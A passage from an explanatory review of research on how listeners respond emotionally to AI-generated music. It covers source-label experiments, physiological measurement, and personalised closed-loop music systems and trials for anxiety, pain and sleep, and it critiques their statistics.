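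The comparisons of human and AI music all used different music for each source, so differences in what listeners felt could come from the tempo, the instruments, the recording quality or the choice of piece. Experiments that give the same recording different source labels avoid this problem, but they test how beliefs about AI affect listeners, not what a generator can do.

### What bodily measures can add

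Skin or pupil sensors can record a listener's responses throughout a piece without interrupting her to ask how she feels. If a tense passage resolves halfway through, the measurements might show whether she became less aroused at that moment, which a single rating at the end would miss. The measurements also don't depend on her vocabulary or on what she is willing to admit.

Identifying the feeling from such a signal is much harder. Suppose a listener's pupils widen in 80% of the moments when music moves her, and in 60% of the moments when she is trying to make sense of something unfamiliar. If the two kinds of moment are equally common and never coincide, she is being moved in 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, of the moments when her pupils widen. Someone who ignored her pupils and guessed would be right half the time. Combining several measures can help only if their errors differ, and researchers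 must still ask people what they feel to learn what each pattern means.

Brain recordings currently have the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues trained a program to predict from EEG, pulse and blood-oxygen signals whether a listener had reported high or low valence and high or low arousal. When tested on people it hadn't been trained on, it was right 66% of the time for valence and 72% for arousal. Even a perfect version could only sort listeners into four combinations of valence and arousal, so it couldn't distinguish tender regret from plain sadness if both felt unpleasant and low in arousal.

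The labels capture mixed feelings even less accurately. The researchers counted ratings above 5 as high and ratings below 5 as low, but they replaced a rating of exactly 5 with the mood the clip was supposed to have. If the woman who resigned felt relief and regret equally and marked the middle of the valence scale, the program would be trained as though she had felt the mood specified in the prompt.

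## What changes when listeners are told a machine made the music

Someone may enjoy a sad piano piece, learn that a generator made it, and then say that it no longer moves her. The music is the same, so learning its source must have changed her response. If she had known the source from the start and felt unmoved, nobody could tell whether the piece was dull or the knowledge had put her off. Researchers separate these explanations by playing everyone the same recording and changing only the source label, which is what they tell listeners about who or what made it.

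In this invented example, the human recording scores 5 points higher than the AI recording because of its sound, and labeling either one "AI" lowers its score by 4 points.

| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 60 | 56 |
| AI recording | 55 | 51 |

When both recordings are truthfully labeled, listeners rate the human one 9 points higher (60 versus 51), but this comparison can't separate the effects of sound and label. Playing one recording under both labels shows that belief about who made it accounts for 4 points. The other 5 come from the sound, and can be measured by playing both recordings under the same label.

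Real labels are messier. "AI" may suggest a cheap product or a threat to musicians as well as a maker without feelings.

### Classical, piano and pop

Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023), in *AI composer bias*, first asked people to guess whether a person or an AI had composed various excerpts. People liked the music less when they thought an AI had composed it, but they may have guessed AI because they disliked the music. The researchers therefore began assigning the labels themselves. People liked classical excerpts less when told that an AI had composed them, but the label made no difference for electronic music. The researchers suggest that electronic music already sounds like something an AI would make, so the label doesn't clash with it.

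Ansani, Giombini and colleagues (2025), in *AI Performer Bias*, tested performance instead of composition. They showed 120 people videos of three classical piano pieces, each in two versions with identical audio. In one version a professional pianist pretended to play, and in the other the piano played by itself, supposedly controlled by an AI. People found the pianist's version more likeable, engaging and pleasant, and better in quality. They also described differences in rhythm, tempo, dynamics and dissonance, none of which existed. The effect varied with people's attitudes towards AI but not with their musical training.

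Both versions had the same sound, but one showed a pianist and the other an empty stool. A pianist's movements can look tender or agitated, so some of the effect may come from what people saw rather than what they believed about AI.

Chia, Hartanto and Tong found no general penalty for labelling pop songs as AI-made. They played 64 people eight AI-generated songs, randomly labelling four as human-made and four as AI-made. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes the excerpts as 30 seconds of the chorus. Each was credited to an invented composer, such as "Victoria Moore" or "TuneSoft". According to He and Sun, songs labelled as AI scored higher for positive emotion, and most other ratings didn't differ. This suggests the penalty depends on genre, though one small study can't rule out a modest penalty for pop.

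### Reported intensity and the body

Two experiments by Dunham, van Kleef and Stamkou (2025), with 50 and 372 people, come closer to measuring felt emotion. According to He and Sun's summary, people who believed an AI had made the music appreciated it less and reported less intense emotion than people who believed a person had made the same music. The effects were stronger among listeners who thought only humans can be creative.

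Listeners also showed lower parasympathetic activity when they believed that AI had made the music. The parasympathetic nerves slow the heart and help the body rest, so lower activity means a less relaxed state. Dunham and colleagues interpret this as a response to threat. But parasympathetic activity can also fall when people concentrate, and listeners told that a machine made the music may listen harder for flaws. The result is good evidence that a belief can affect the body, but weaker evidence that listeners felt threatened.

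In Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri's study of calm and upbeat tracks, too, participants were often more moved by a track when they believed a person had composed it, according to MIT Media Lab. However, Agudo and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference in an emotion rating between listeners told that a piece was made by a person and those told that the same piece was made by an AI, even though listeners thought less of its quality when told an AI had made it.

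### The same AI music presented as soundtracks

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, used music that an AI really had made. They wrote 38 prompts from the feelings in GEMS, such as "a joyful, bouncy, animated trance song", and gave each one to Suno v3.5 and Stable Audio 2.0. This produced 76 instrumental pieces in 15 subgenres. They assigned 178 listeners at random to three groups:

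- 56 were told that an AI had composed the music
- 63 were told that it came from film soundtracks
- 59 were told that some pieces were by people and some by AI, and had to guess which

Each person heard 18 pieces and rated how strongly they felt each of the nine GEMS feelings, from 0 to 100. The researchers first averaged the ratings of each piece within each group and compared the three sets of 76 averages. Mean intensity was 28.76 in the "soundtracks" group, 23.38 in the "AI" group and 21.91 in the guessing group. The difference between the "soundtracks" and "AI" groups was highly significant.

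This analysis treats the 76 pieces as 76 separate pieces of evidence, but the same 63 people produced all the soundtrack averages. If that group happened to include several people who give high ratings to everything, they would have raised the average of nearly every piece. The calculation behind the significant result implies that chance would typically produce a difference of only 0.8 points between the two groups:

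√(5.05²/76 + 5.28²/76) ≈ 0.84

Here 5.05 and 5.28 are the standard deviations across pieces. Listeners differed from one another far more than pieces did, with standard deviations of 14.3 and 16.3 in these two groups. Chance differences between groups of people are therefore much larger:

√(14.3²/63 + 16.3²/56) ≈ 2.8

The researchers' second analysis was a mixed-effects model, which gives every listener and every piece its own baseline:

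rating = overall level + label effect + listener's baseline + piece's baseline + other factors + error

In a model that also included factors such as attitudes towards AI, personality and which generator made the piece, the soundtrack label added 3.5 points compared with the AI label, but the effect wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 8.2). The data are consistent with no effect or a fairly large one.

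Stammer and colleagues conclude that attitudes towards AI, more than the label, caused the original difference. I doubt attitudes are needed to explain it. Even when the researchers averaged each listener's ratings without adjusting for attitudes, the groups' intensity scores of 31.0, 29.2 and 29.4 didn't differ significantly. (These averages are higher than the ones for each piece, by over 7 points in the guessing group, so the two analyses probably calculated intensity differently.) People who viewed AI more favourably reported stronger feelings, with a correlation of 0.31, but the link was about equally strong in all three groups. A listener who thinks she is hearing a film soundtrack has no obvious reason to let her opinion of AI affect her answer, so the correlation may partly reflect a general openness to new things.

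The evidence for an effect on liking is somewhat better. Listeners who were told the music came from a soundtrack liked it more than those who were told an AI made it, even when the researchers compared people instead of pieces. In the full model, though, this difference also fell just short of significance.

"Soundtrack" is also an imperfect substitute for a "human" label. Many people associate film music with stories and strong emotions, so the "soundtrack" label may have raised ratings without the AI label lowering them. Ratings in the guessing group were about as low as in the AI group, which fits this explanation but would also fit if suspecting AI puts listeners off as much as being told.

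The choice of generator had a clearer effect than the label. Suno's pieces scored 4.4 points higher for intensity than Stable Audio's. The confidence interval was narrow, from 3.8 to 5.1, because every listener heard both.

Stammer and colleagues don't report whether listeners felt the emotion named in the prompt. Their analysis uses overall intensity, so a piece prompted to be tender would score just as well if it made people feel powerful. The score also seems to be an average of the nine ratings, so a piece that evoked tenderness at 90 and nothing else would score 10, while one that evoked all nine feelings at 20 would score 20. Since the researchers have the prompts and all nine ratings, they could still check whether the "tender" pieces made people feel more tender than the others did, and whether the label changed that.

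### Fewer imagined stories

People often imagine a story while they listen to instrumental music. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, studied whether people do this less when they think an AI made the music. Imagining a story is closer to resonance than a liking rating is, because it involves finding meaning in the music.

In the first of two preregistered studies, 99 Americans heard six one-minute pieces by composers including Mozart, Debussy and Schoenberg. Software played the notes to make it plausible that a computer had composed them. After each piece, people reported whether they had imagined a story, how engaging the piece was, and whether they thought a person or a computer had composed it. The more confident they were that a person had composed a piece, the more likely they were to have imagined a story and the more engaging they found it. The researchers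 point out that the influence could run the other way, since someone who has just imagined a chase may conclude that a person wrote the music.

The second study settled this by assigning the labels. Three hundred people heard four pieces composed by humans and four that the program AIVA composed to imitate them, all played with a piano sound. During each piece, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI".

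| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined a story | 57% | 50% |
| Engagement with the story (1–6) | 3.42 | 3.23 |

Both differences were significant but small, and neither depended significantly on who had really composed the piece. The AI label reduced the number of stories by about one for every 14 pieces.

Wu and Holmes could detect such small effects because each person heard music under both labels, so differences between generous and strict raters cancelled out. If half of the 300 had seen only "human" and half only "AI", chance would typically have produced an engagement gap of √(2 × 1.15²/150), or 0.13 points, and a gap of 0.19 wouldn't have been significant. Stammer and colleagues showed each listener only one label, which made small effects harder to detect. But showing both labels lets people see what is being compared, and some may have given the answers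 they thought the researchers wanted.

Listeners also heard less intent to express something in music labelled as AI. Their ratings of this intent predicted whether they imagined a story, even after the researchers controlled for the label. People may therefore stop looking for a story when they think nobody is telling one, which would fit Levinson's theory of the musical persona. However, this part of the analysis was exploratory, and listeners enjoyed the AI-labelled pieces less, which could also have made them less likely to imagine a story.

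In a further exploratory analysis, the topics of the stories didn't depend on listeners' beliefs about the composer. Belief may have more effect on whether listeners engage with a piece than on what they hear in it.

### An AI maker and an immoral maker

Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, compared the effect of an AI maker with that of a morally bad maker. They played 400 people in Britain and the United States three pop songs written and performed by humans, with the lyrics re-recorded in Norwegian so that listeners wouldn't understand them. Half the listeners read that the songs were by human musicians, and half read that they were by AI models.

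Before each song, listeners read a moral, immoral or neutral description of its maker. For example, one description was of a musician who had bullied and exploited young artists, and another was of an AI model that wrote songs to comfort grieving people and was used in more than 50 clinics. Listeners then rated the nine GEMS feelings, how moved and connected they felt, and how beautiful, likeable and creative the song was.

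Immoral descriptions made people feel 5.4 points less moved and 6.9 points less connected on a 100-point scale than neutral ones did. They also weakened the gentler GEMS feelings, such as tenderness and wonder, by 5.1 points. Neither moral descriptions nor attributing the songs to AI had a significant effect on any measure.

That last result doesn't show that an AI label is harmless. With neutral descriptions, listeners in the AI groups felt 4.3 points less moved than those in the human groups, a difference nearly as large as the effect of immorality. But the confidence interval ran from a drop of 10.4 points to a rise of 1.8. The estimate for AI was about twice as uncertain as the one for immorality because each person read only about humans or only about AI, but read all three kinds of moral description. The descriptions also mentioned the researchers who built the models, and listeners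 may have been judging those people.

The effect of immorality suggests another explanation for the penalty on AI music. Some listeners in Stammer and colleagues' study complained that generators learn from musicians' work without consent and take their jobs. For these listeners, the label "AI" may have the same effect as a description of an exploitative artist. If disapproval is the main cause, the penalty should shrink when the label adds that the musicians agreed and were paid, but not if the main cause is that listeners don't think anyone is trying to tell them something. Fleckenstein and colleagues warn, however, that reading about abuse may have put people in a bad mood, which would lower their ratings of any song.

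### Two pathways

To explain these mixed results, He and Sun propose a model with two pathways. In the acoustic–affective pathway, features of the sound such as tempo, mode and timbre produce fairly quick responses, including arousal and recognition of an emotion. In the source-based appraisal pathway, beliefs about the maker lead to judgements about intention, effort, authenticity and human experience, which affect liking, perceived quality and engagement. The pathways can influence each other, and their strength may depend on the genre and the listener.

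The model implies that source labels should affect considered judgements more than immediate feelings.

| Study | Lower with an AI label | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shank and colleagues | Liking of classical music | Liking of electronic music |
| Ansani and colleagues | Liking, quality, engagement, valence | Arousal |
| Chia and colleagues | Nothing in general (positive emotion rose) | Most ratings |
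| Dunham and colleagues | Appreciation, emotional intensity, parasympathetic activity | |
| Stammer and colleagues | Liking, in some analyses | Intensity, once listeners' differences count |
| Wu and Holmes | Imagined stories, engagement | What the stories were about |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | | All emotional and aesthetic ratings |

The piano study fits well, because the label changed every judgement except arousal. An older experiment by Friedman and Taylor (2014), described by Fleckenstein and colleagues, also fits, because a "computer composed" label lowered liking and perceived quality for happy music but not valence or arousal. Yurdum and colleagues found that arousal ratings depended much more on the song than on the listener, while the reverse was true of valence. This may explain why labels don't change arousal, since beliefs come from the listener and so have more scope to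 change how pleasant the music feels than how stirring it is.

Other results don't fit the expected pattern well. Dunham and colleagues found changes in reported intensity and bodily responses, which should depend mostly on the sound. Chia and colleagues found the opposite of the pattern, since the label changed positive emotion and left most judgements unchanged. Describing a maker as immoral weakened felt emotion nearly as much as it lowered liking, so what people think of a maker can clearly affect what they feel.

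He and Sun's model can accommodate all of this because its pathways interact and many conditions can alter them, but that flexibility makes it hard to refute. The model is useful for sorting the evidence, and it would become testable if it specified in advance which responses a label should leave unchanged. Measuring arousal from moment to moment would help, since a purely acoustic response to a sudden loud chord should be the same whether the music is labeled as human-made or AI-generated.

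### Failing to tell the difference

Companies and journalists often cite a different kind of test, which measures whether listeners can identify AI-generated music. The streaming service Deezer (2025) had the polling firm Ipsos play two fully AI-generated tracks and one human-made track to 9,000 people in eight countries and ask whether each was fully AI-generated; 97% "failed". TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three tracks were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the band Juicy Lucy.

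Deezer didn't explain the scoring in its announcement. If passing meant getting all three tracks right, random guessing would have produced a 12.5% pass rate, well above the actual 3%. One likely reason is that people assumed most music is human. Someone who answers "human" 80% of the time, regardless of the track, would identify one human track and two AI tracks correctly with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%. The figure, which rests on only three tracks, may therefore reflect what people expected in October 2025 more than how well they could hear a difference.

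Even if no listener could tell AI music from human music, that wouldn't show that AI music is as expressive as human music. Ipsos didn't ask what emotion people heard or felt. Bland hold music by a person and by a generator could be impossible to tell apart because neither expresses much. A listener can also find one song more moving than another without knowing whether people or generators tend to make more moving songs, which may have happened in Chen and Collins's study of Japanese pop. Conversely, listeners can easily tell a harpsichord from a piano, though both can play a convincing lament.

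### Labels outside the laboratory

Many listeners can't reliably hear whether music is AI-generated, so their beliefs will often depend on labels. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, Apple Music and Spotify introduced labelling systems in spring 2026 that rely on record labels and distributors to disclose the use of AI, while Deezer detects and tags AI tracks itself. In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening to it.

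Listeners may object less to AI music once they hear it. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) summarises three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. When asked in the abstract, 88% of consumers preferred human-made music, but after hearing up to a minute of an AI-generated song, they rated it equally highly whether it was labelled as AI or human-made. They were still 15 to 25% less willing to replay AI music they enjoyed, explore the artist or share it. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that people will also pay less for music they know is AI-generated, an effect that Music Business Worldwide attributes mainly to pop listeners. An AI label could therefore limit a song's emotional effect even when it doesn't change the first impression, because people who don't replay a song have little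 chance to become attached to it.

The woman who resigned already knows a machine made her piece, because she wrote the prompt. None of these experiments tested people in her position. Listeners who saw "AI" on a screen had no reason to think anyone had meant anything by the music, whereas she knows what she was trying to express. She might therefore not apply the usual penalty to her piece, though a friend who hears it might.

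## Fitting music to one listener at one moment

The woman who resigned could want her piano piece to mirror her relief and regret, or to be bright enough to lift her out of the regret. She could also want it to do both in turn, starting heavy and gradually becoming lighter. Music therapists call this the iso principle, from the Greek for "equal", because the music begins by matching the patient's mood.

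She can ask a generator for any of these in a prompt. A system that adapts to her without detailed instructions needs some way to tell how she feels, what would help, and whether the last piece worked.

### Does it help to match the mood first?

The psychiatrist Ira Altshuler proposed the iso principle in 1945 as a way to move patients from depressed to energised or from anxious to relaxed. Therapists still use it widely, and software developers have adopted it. In a trial by Mallik and Russo (2022), *The effects of music & auditory beat stimulation on anxiety*, listeners marked their mood on the valence–arousal plane. A program from the company LUCID then predicted which sequence of tracks would best lead them from that mood to calm.

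The principle has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Starcke, Mayr and von Georgi (2021), in *Emotion Modulation through Music after Sadness Induction*, showed 107 healthy adults a film scene in which a boy tries to wake his dead father. They then heard two classical pieces of about 90 seconds each, in one of four sequences: sad-sad, sad-happy, happy-happy or happy-sad. On a scale of positive feeling from 10 to 50, the sad-happy group finished 5.5 points above the sad-sad group and 6.0 above the happy-sad group. Its lead over the happy-happy group wasn't significant.

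Both significant differences are between people who had just heard a happy piece and people who had just heard a sad one, so the same differences would appear if only the last piece mattered. Comparing the sad-happy group with the happy-happy group tests whether starting with a sad piece helps, but the experiment was too small to settle this. The published standard errors were about 2.3 points, so an advantage of less than about 4.5 points would probably have gone unnoticed. *A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* (2026) nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that a sad song followed by a happy one works better than two happy songs.

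A trial with patients was less encouraging. Ratcliff, Prinsloo and colleagues (2014), in *Music Therapy for Patients Who Have Undergone Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant*, randomly assigned 90 people to three groups. One group worked with a music therapist to make two iso CDs, one moving from fast, tense music to slow, relaxed music and the other from slow, sad music to fast, joyful music. Another group made a relaxing CD and an energising CD from the same database, with the tracks in any order. The rest received usual care. Both music groups felt better after listening, but the iso CDs had no advantage after the final session. Over the following month, patients with the unstructured CDs reported slightly larger improvements. Neither kind of CD had a lasting effect on quality of life.

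This was a good test of track order, because both music groups chose their own music and spent the same amount of time with a therapist. It was a weaker test of matching, because each CD started from a fixed mood that the patient might not have been in that day.

Software can measure a listener's starting mood each time. *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026) reviews a Japanese experiment in which a generator estimated 20 listeners' emotions from EEG and used the iso principle to lead them towards a target emotion. The generator produced the target emotions better with information about the listeners than without it. However, the researchers also used EEG to judge whether the listeners had reached the target.

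### What a system needs to know about the listener

Detecting the woman's mood doesn't show what effect she wants the music to have, so she has to specify it or the system has to infer it. The system also needs information about her associations with different kinds of music. Slow piano music might comfort most people but remind her of the hotel lobby where she used to meet difficult clients. Listeners differ so much in what they feel that the average response to a piece is a poor guide to hers.

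In *MusicTwins*, Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026) tried to model individual listeners. They used the writings of 85 Reddit users to train an audio-language model to answer questions about music as a particular person would. The model receives a written summary of each person's background, personality and musical life, and can retrieve what the person wrote about particular pieces. The musical profile separates how the person perceives music, what they associate with it, what they like, what it makes them feel and what they do with it.

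The test used 600 questions about ten people who were not in the training data. Another language model judged the answers by comparing them with what those people had written. Training raised the overall score for musical responses from 45.5 to 56.7 out of 100. Fitting a new piece to someone requires predicting a reaction that their profile doesn't directly state. On questions that tested this, the score rose only from 31.5 to 40.7, or about 2.6 on the judge's original scale of 1 to 5. These scores would be easier to interpret alongside results from a test that gave the model the wrong person's profile, because a sensible generic answer can resemble what many people would write.

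The trained model also declined only 58% of the questions that had no supported answer. A system that makes up a listener's fond memory of cello music could choose the wrong piece for them.

MusicTwins treats a person's tastes and reactions as stable. It could help a system avoid music a listener dislikes, such as hotel-lobby piano, but a user or another program would have to supply the listener's current mood.

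### Asking and watching

Asking is the simplest way to learn someone's mood, and the only one that can easily identify a feeling as specific as regret. A slider takes a second to use but records only a number. A language model could ask the woman what she regrets and whether she wants to dwell on it, then pass her answers to the generator in words, which would preserve the mixture of feelings and what they are about. But people don't always know how they feel, and answering questions about a bad day can change the mood the system is meant to measure.

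Behaviour requires no questions. Xu (2026), in *MeloTune*, describes an iPhone app that chooses existing songs from Apple Music or Spotify and learns from skips, completed songs, changes in volume and an optional mood dial. It starts with a general estimate of how arousing a song is and adjusts it for the listener:

personal arousal = general estimate + *δ* × *c*

Here *δ* is an adjustment learned for that genre and time of day, and *c* is the app's confidence, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first 20 observations. In one session, a listener's reactions to pop produced an adjustment of −0.179 at full confidence. On a scale from −1 to +1, a pop song with a general estimate of 0.40 would have an estimate of 0.22 for this listener. With only five observations, the same adjustment would reduce the estimate to about 0.36.

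Skips are ambiguous, though, because the listener may find a song too energetic, dislike the singer or have heard it too often. MeloTune uses the mood dial to interpret some skips, but the dial can't identify all of these reasons. Liessens Dujardin and Miao keep behaviour separate from preference because someone might replay a piece to analyse it rather than because they like it.

Xu uses valence and arousal because streaming catalogues already rate songs on similar scales. A finer description of the listener would be little use to MeloTune if the app couldn't search for songs that fit. MeloTune also estimates how quickly valence and arousal are changing, predicts the listener's state five minutes ahead and queues songs for that state. It couldn't make the same kind of prediction from words like "wistful" and "relieved" without first turning them into numbers.

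The predictions are still rough. The app replaces a playlist when its target moves by more than 15 points on a 100-point scale, but its energy estimates were off by an average of 18.2 points in sessions held back from training. Xu trained the prediction model on only 204 sessions, all Xu's own. As of April 2026, Xu had published observations from the live app but no controlled comparison with ordinary recommendations.

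### Pulse, skin and brain signals

Heart rate, like skin conductance, mainly indicates arousal. A pulse of 95 could mean that the listener is anxious or excited, or has just climbed the stairs.

Some systems use the listener's pulse to choose music. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Music Therapy*, built a prototype from a headband with one forehead electrode, costing about $200, and a $30 fingertip pulse sensor. After a six-minute session, the system recommends relaxing music from a library of 26 tracks, with a tempo at or slightly below the user's heart rate. This assumes that matching tempo to pulse helps people relax, but there is little evidence that heartbeats synchronize with music. A language model also writes a report on the session. One sample report describes an increase in slow brain waves as "heightened intuitive activity", a far more specific claim than one electrode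 can justify.

EEG may also provide information about valence. Many systems rely on frontal alpha asymmetry, the difference in alpha waves (about 8 to 13 cycles per second) between the left and right sides of the forehead. Weaker alpha waves on the left suggest more brain activity there, which some researchers associate with positive feelings and the urge to approach something.

Monroy-D'Croz, Ramirez-Melendez and Cespedes-Guevara (2026), in *A Minimalist Brain–Computer Musical Interface for Real-Time Emotion-Driven Sonification*, tested whether brain signals from two electrodes were enough to fit music to a listener's emotions in real time. Their system turned the signal into piano and string music, with brighter scales for higher estimated valence and faster tempi for higher arousal. In each of 16 trials, 22 people tried to make themselves feel happy or sad for 30 seconds while the music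 responded. Many recalled personal losses or successes. The signal didn't reliably distinguish between attempts to feel happy and attempts to feel sad. The instructions and the time elapsed together explained 0.4% of its variation.

The participants may have felt the emotions without the electrodes detecting them. The researchers didn't measure what people felt during the trials, and the 14-second pauses may have been too short for one mood to fade before the next. The music could also have changed the brain activity that was controlling it. Even so, a system that can't distinguish deliberate happiness from deliberate sadness has little chance of detecting a mixed emotion such as relief with regret.

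### A closed loop, step by step

*MindMelody* uses a more complex decoder and adds a text-to-music model. It is a closed loop, meaning that it measures the listener, changes the music and measures again. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, describe four steps:

1. A neural network estimates the listener's valence and arousal from EEG, along with how they have been changing.
2. A program describes this state in words and looks up relevant advice in a database of about 1,000 entries on music therapy and psychology. A language model uses the advice to write a plan covering tempo, instruments, texture, loudness in each section and the intended emotional path.
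3. MusicGen produces ten seconds of music from the plan. An added controller also feeds it the valence and arousal values and their intended changes.
4. After the listener has heard the music, the network reads her EEG again and the system sets a new target.

The plan may contain more emotional detail than the measurement. If the plan includes the word "wistful", the language model added it, because the first step produced only valence and arousal.

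The rule for the new target is:

next target = measured state + *α* × (final target − measured state)

Suppose the woman's measured valence and arousal are (0.3, 0.8), so she is unhappy and agitated, and the final target is (0.7, 0.3). The difference is (0.4, −0.5). With a step size *α* of 0.5, the system adds half of that difference to her measured state, so the next target is (0.5, 0.55). If she reached every intermediate target exactly, the gap would halve each round, and after three rounds she would be at about (0.65, 0.36).

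The step size, *α*, determines how closely the system follows the iso principle. A small *α* keeps the music near her present mood, while an *α* of 1 directs it straight to the final target. An *α* of 0 would only mirror her mood, but MindMelody's rule excludes that value.

All of this depends on the decoder, which Zhang and colleagues trained on DEAP, a collection of EEG recordings from 32 people who watched music videos. On people it hadn't been trained on, it was 76.8% accurate for valence and 72.4% for arousal, presumably in classifying each as high or low. If the errors are independent, it gets both right about 56% of the time (0.768 × 0.724), but the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 72%, depending on how often the errors coincide.

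The update rule needs numbers, not just "high" or "low". On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with people's ratings, the decoder scored 0.43 for valence and 0.39 for arousal. A decoding error can easily stall the loop. If the woman's valence is 0.5 but the decoder estimates 0.3, the next target in the example is 0.5, where she already is.

In the pilot study, each participant tried four kinds of music in random order, without knowing which was which. The first three rows of the table are ratings from 1 to 5.

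| Average result | Human-selected playlist | Text prompt only | Text with fixed valence and arousal | Full MindMelody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 4.34 | 3.89 | 3.96 | 4.12 |
| Match with emotion | 4.06 | 3.74 | 3.88 | 4.21 |
| Helpfulness | 4.01 | 3.68 | 3.82 | 4.18 |
| Gain in valence | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Distance from target arousal | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The playlist beat both simpler kinds of generated music on every measure. The full system beat the playlist on everything except naturalness, which suggests its closer control made up for MusicGen's weaker sound.

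But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people took part, so the lead over the playlist could be due to chance. The difference between valence gains of 0.22 and 0.18 would be statistically significant only with about 21 or more participants, assuming that the published standard deviations describe differences between people and that each person's results with the two kinds of music were unrelated.

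The valence and arousal results also came from EEG. Music that made people close their eyes or relax their foreheads could change the signal, and so raise the score, without making anyone happier. The ratings of helpfulness avoid this problem and favour MindMelody, though by only 0.17 points. The study also counts any rise in valence as an improvement, so if the woman wanted music that matched her regret and got it, her unchanged valence would look like a failure.

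### Trials for anxiety, pain and sleep

A trial can show that people felt better after listening to personalised music without showing that the personalisation helped. Jin distinguishes four possible benefits: those of hearing any music, choosing it for the individual, adjusting it in real time, and making new music instead of using existing recordings. The control group determines which of these a trial can detect.

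The table covers two recent trials and three others that Jin reviews.

| Trial | Listeners | Comparison | What else could explain a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Li | 40 students with moderate anxiety | Before and after | Any music, rest, expectations |
| Mullen and colleagues | 144 people taking medication for anxiety | Pink noise | Any pleasant music |
| Music made from patients' own EEG | 36 orthodontic patients in pain | Talking therapy or no treatment | Any music, novelty |
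| Music made from listeners' own EEG | 70 healthy adults made anxious | Preferred music or silence | Novelty |
| Personalised music for 12 weeks | 500 students | A non-personalised programme | More use or engagement |

Xu and Li (2025), in *AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety*, adapted music to listeners' heart rate variability and skin signals for 20 minutes. Average anxiety scores fell from 18.2 to 11.5. Without a control group, the study can't show whether adapting the music helped.

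Mullen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the dose-response relationship between music and anxiety reduction*, randomly assigned people to four groups. Three heard 12, 24 or 36 minutes of music with added pulsing tones, and the fourth heard 24 minutes of pink noise, a steady hiss somewhat softer than white noise. All three music groups became less anxious than the noise group. But pink noise is a weak comparison, since in a pilot only half the people assigned to 36 minutes of it seem to have listened to the end, and one participant reported nausea and dizziness.

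Preferred music is a much tougher comparison. In the study of 70 adults, the researchers made people anxious twice, and only those who heard music made from their own resting EEG had a significantly smaller rise in anxiety the second time. Jin considers this the one adequate test of whether personalised music works better than fixed music, but it has weaknesses. The EEG group had 30 people and the others 20 each, so a change of the same size was more likely to be significant there. A significant change in one group but not in another also doesn't prove that the groups differ. And people's favourite songs aren't necessarily the ones they would choose when anxious.

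The 500-student trial reported a 25% greater reduction in stress with personalised music. Its programme had several components, so the students may have benefited from using the programme more rather than from better-fitting music. The orthodontic patients who heard music made from their own EEG had less pain on the first four days than untreated patients, but so did those who received talking therapy. Jin describes a sleep trial of 33 young adults. Its main finding was a change in slow brain waves, which other researchers have interpreted as a sign of worse sleep.

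Jin found 21 studies that measured the brain, body or performance. Only three clearly used a trained generative model, and the median sample was 22 people. Eight studies had a control that could isolate some part of what the algorithm added, and all eight favoured the algorithm. That is encouraging, but nobody has independently replicated any of the 21 studies' findings. None of the studies measured what participants expected either, and people who are told that a computer is composing from their own brain waves have good reason to expect something special.

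One system that Jin describes targeted nostalgia, a more specific emotion than most systems aim for. It used an in-ear EEG sensor to choose existing songs for 33 people, updating its choices every 20 seconds. The songs it ranked as most nostalgic produced more nostalgia and well-being than those it ranked lowest, and older listeners' memories became more vivid. This comparison shows that the ranking worked, but not that it was better than a sensible playlist.

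*Self‐Chosen Music as a Contributor to Music‐Induced Analgesia Across Diverse Socio‐Cultural Backgrounds* (2025), a trial outside AI research, has a more useful design. Each participant had 20 minutes of music they chose, music the researchers chose, and a podcast, then underwent a pain test. Comparing the music with the podcast helps separate the effect of music from that of having something to listen to, and comparing the two kinds of music helps isolate the effect of personal choice. A trial of AI music could add generated pieces, some fitted to the listener and some not, and use unfamiliar recordings to control for novelty.

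Larger clinical studies are on the way. *Development and Evaluation of Individualized Music Therapy for Common Mental Disorders* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, July 2026) presents the plan for a programme of AI-supported music for adults with depression, anxiety or insomnia at a Beijing hospital, but reports no results.

### Could mirroring make a low mood worse?

Someone who feels hopeless and receives one hopeless song after another might feel worse. In the experiment by Starcke and colleagues, people who heard two sad pieces finished 1.1 points lower on a nine-point scale of valence than those who heard a sad piece and then a happy one. But a film had already upset the participants, and no group sat in silence, so the experiment can't show whether the sad music deepened their sadness, slowed their recovery or had no effect. Starcke and colleagues also excluded people with depression and anxiety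 disorders, so the result is little evidence about those most at risk.

Sad music can also help. Starcke and colleagues mention that people use it for solace and for "mental work", which means facing a painful experience and thinking it through. A system that answered every sad request with cheerful music would deprive the woman of this help.

Automation adds the risk that small errors accumulate. Suppose a mirroring system estimates a listener's valence as 0.1 lower than it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and plays music to match. If each piece moves her 30% of the way towards the valence it expresses, her valence falls by 0.03 per piece. After ten pieces, it has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, even though the system was designed only to match her mood. A final target chosen by the listener, as in MindMelody's rule, would at least bring the music's valence back up.

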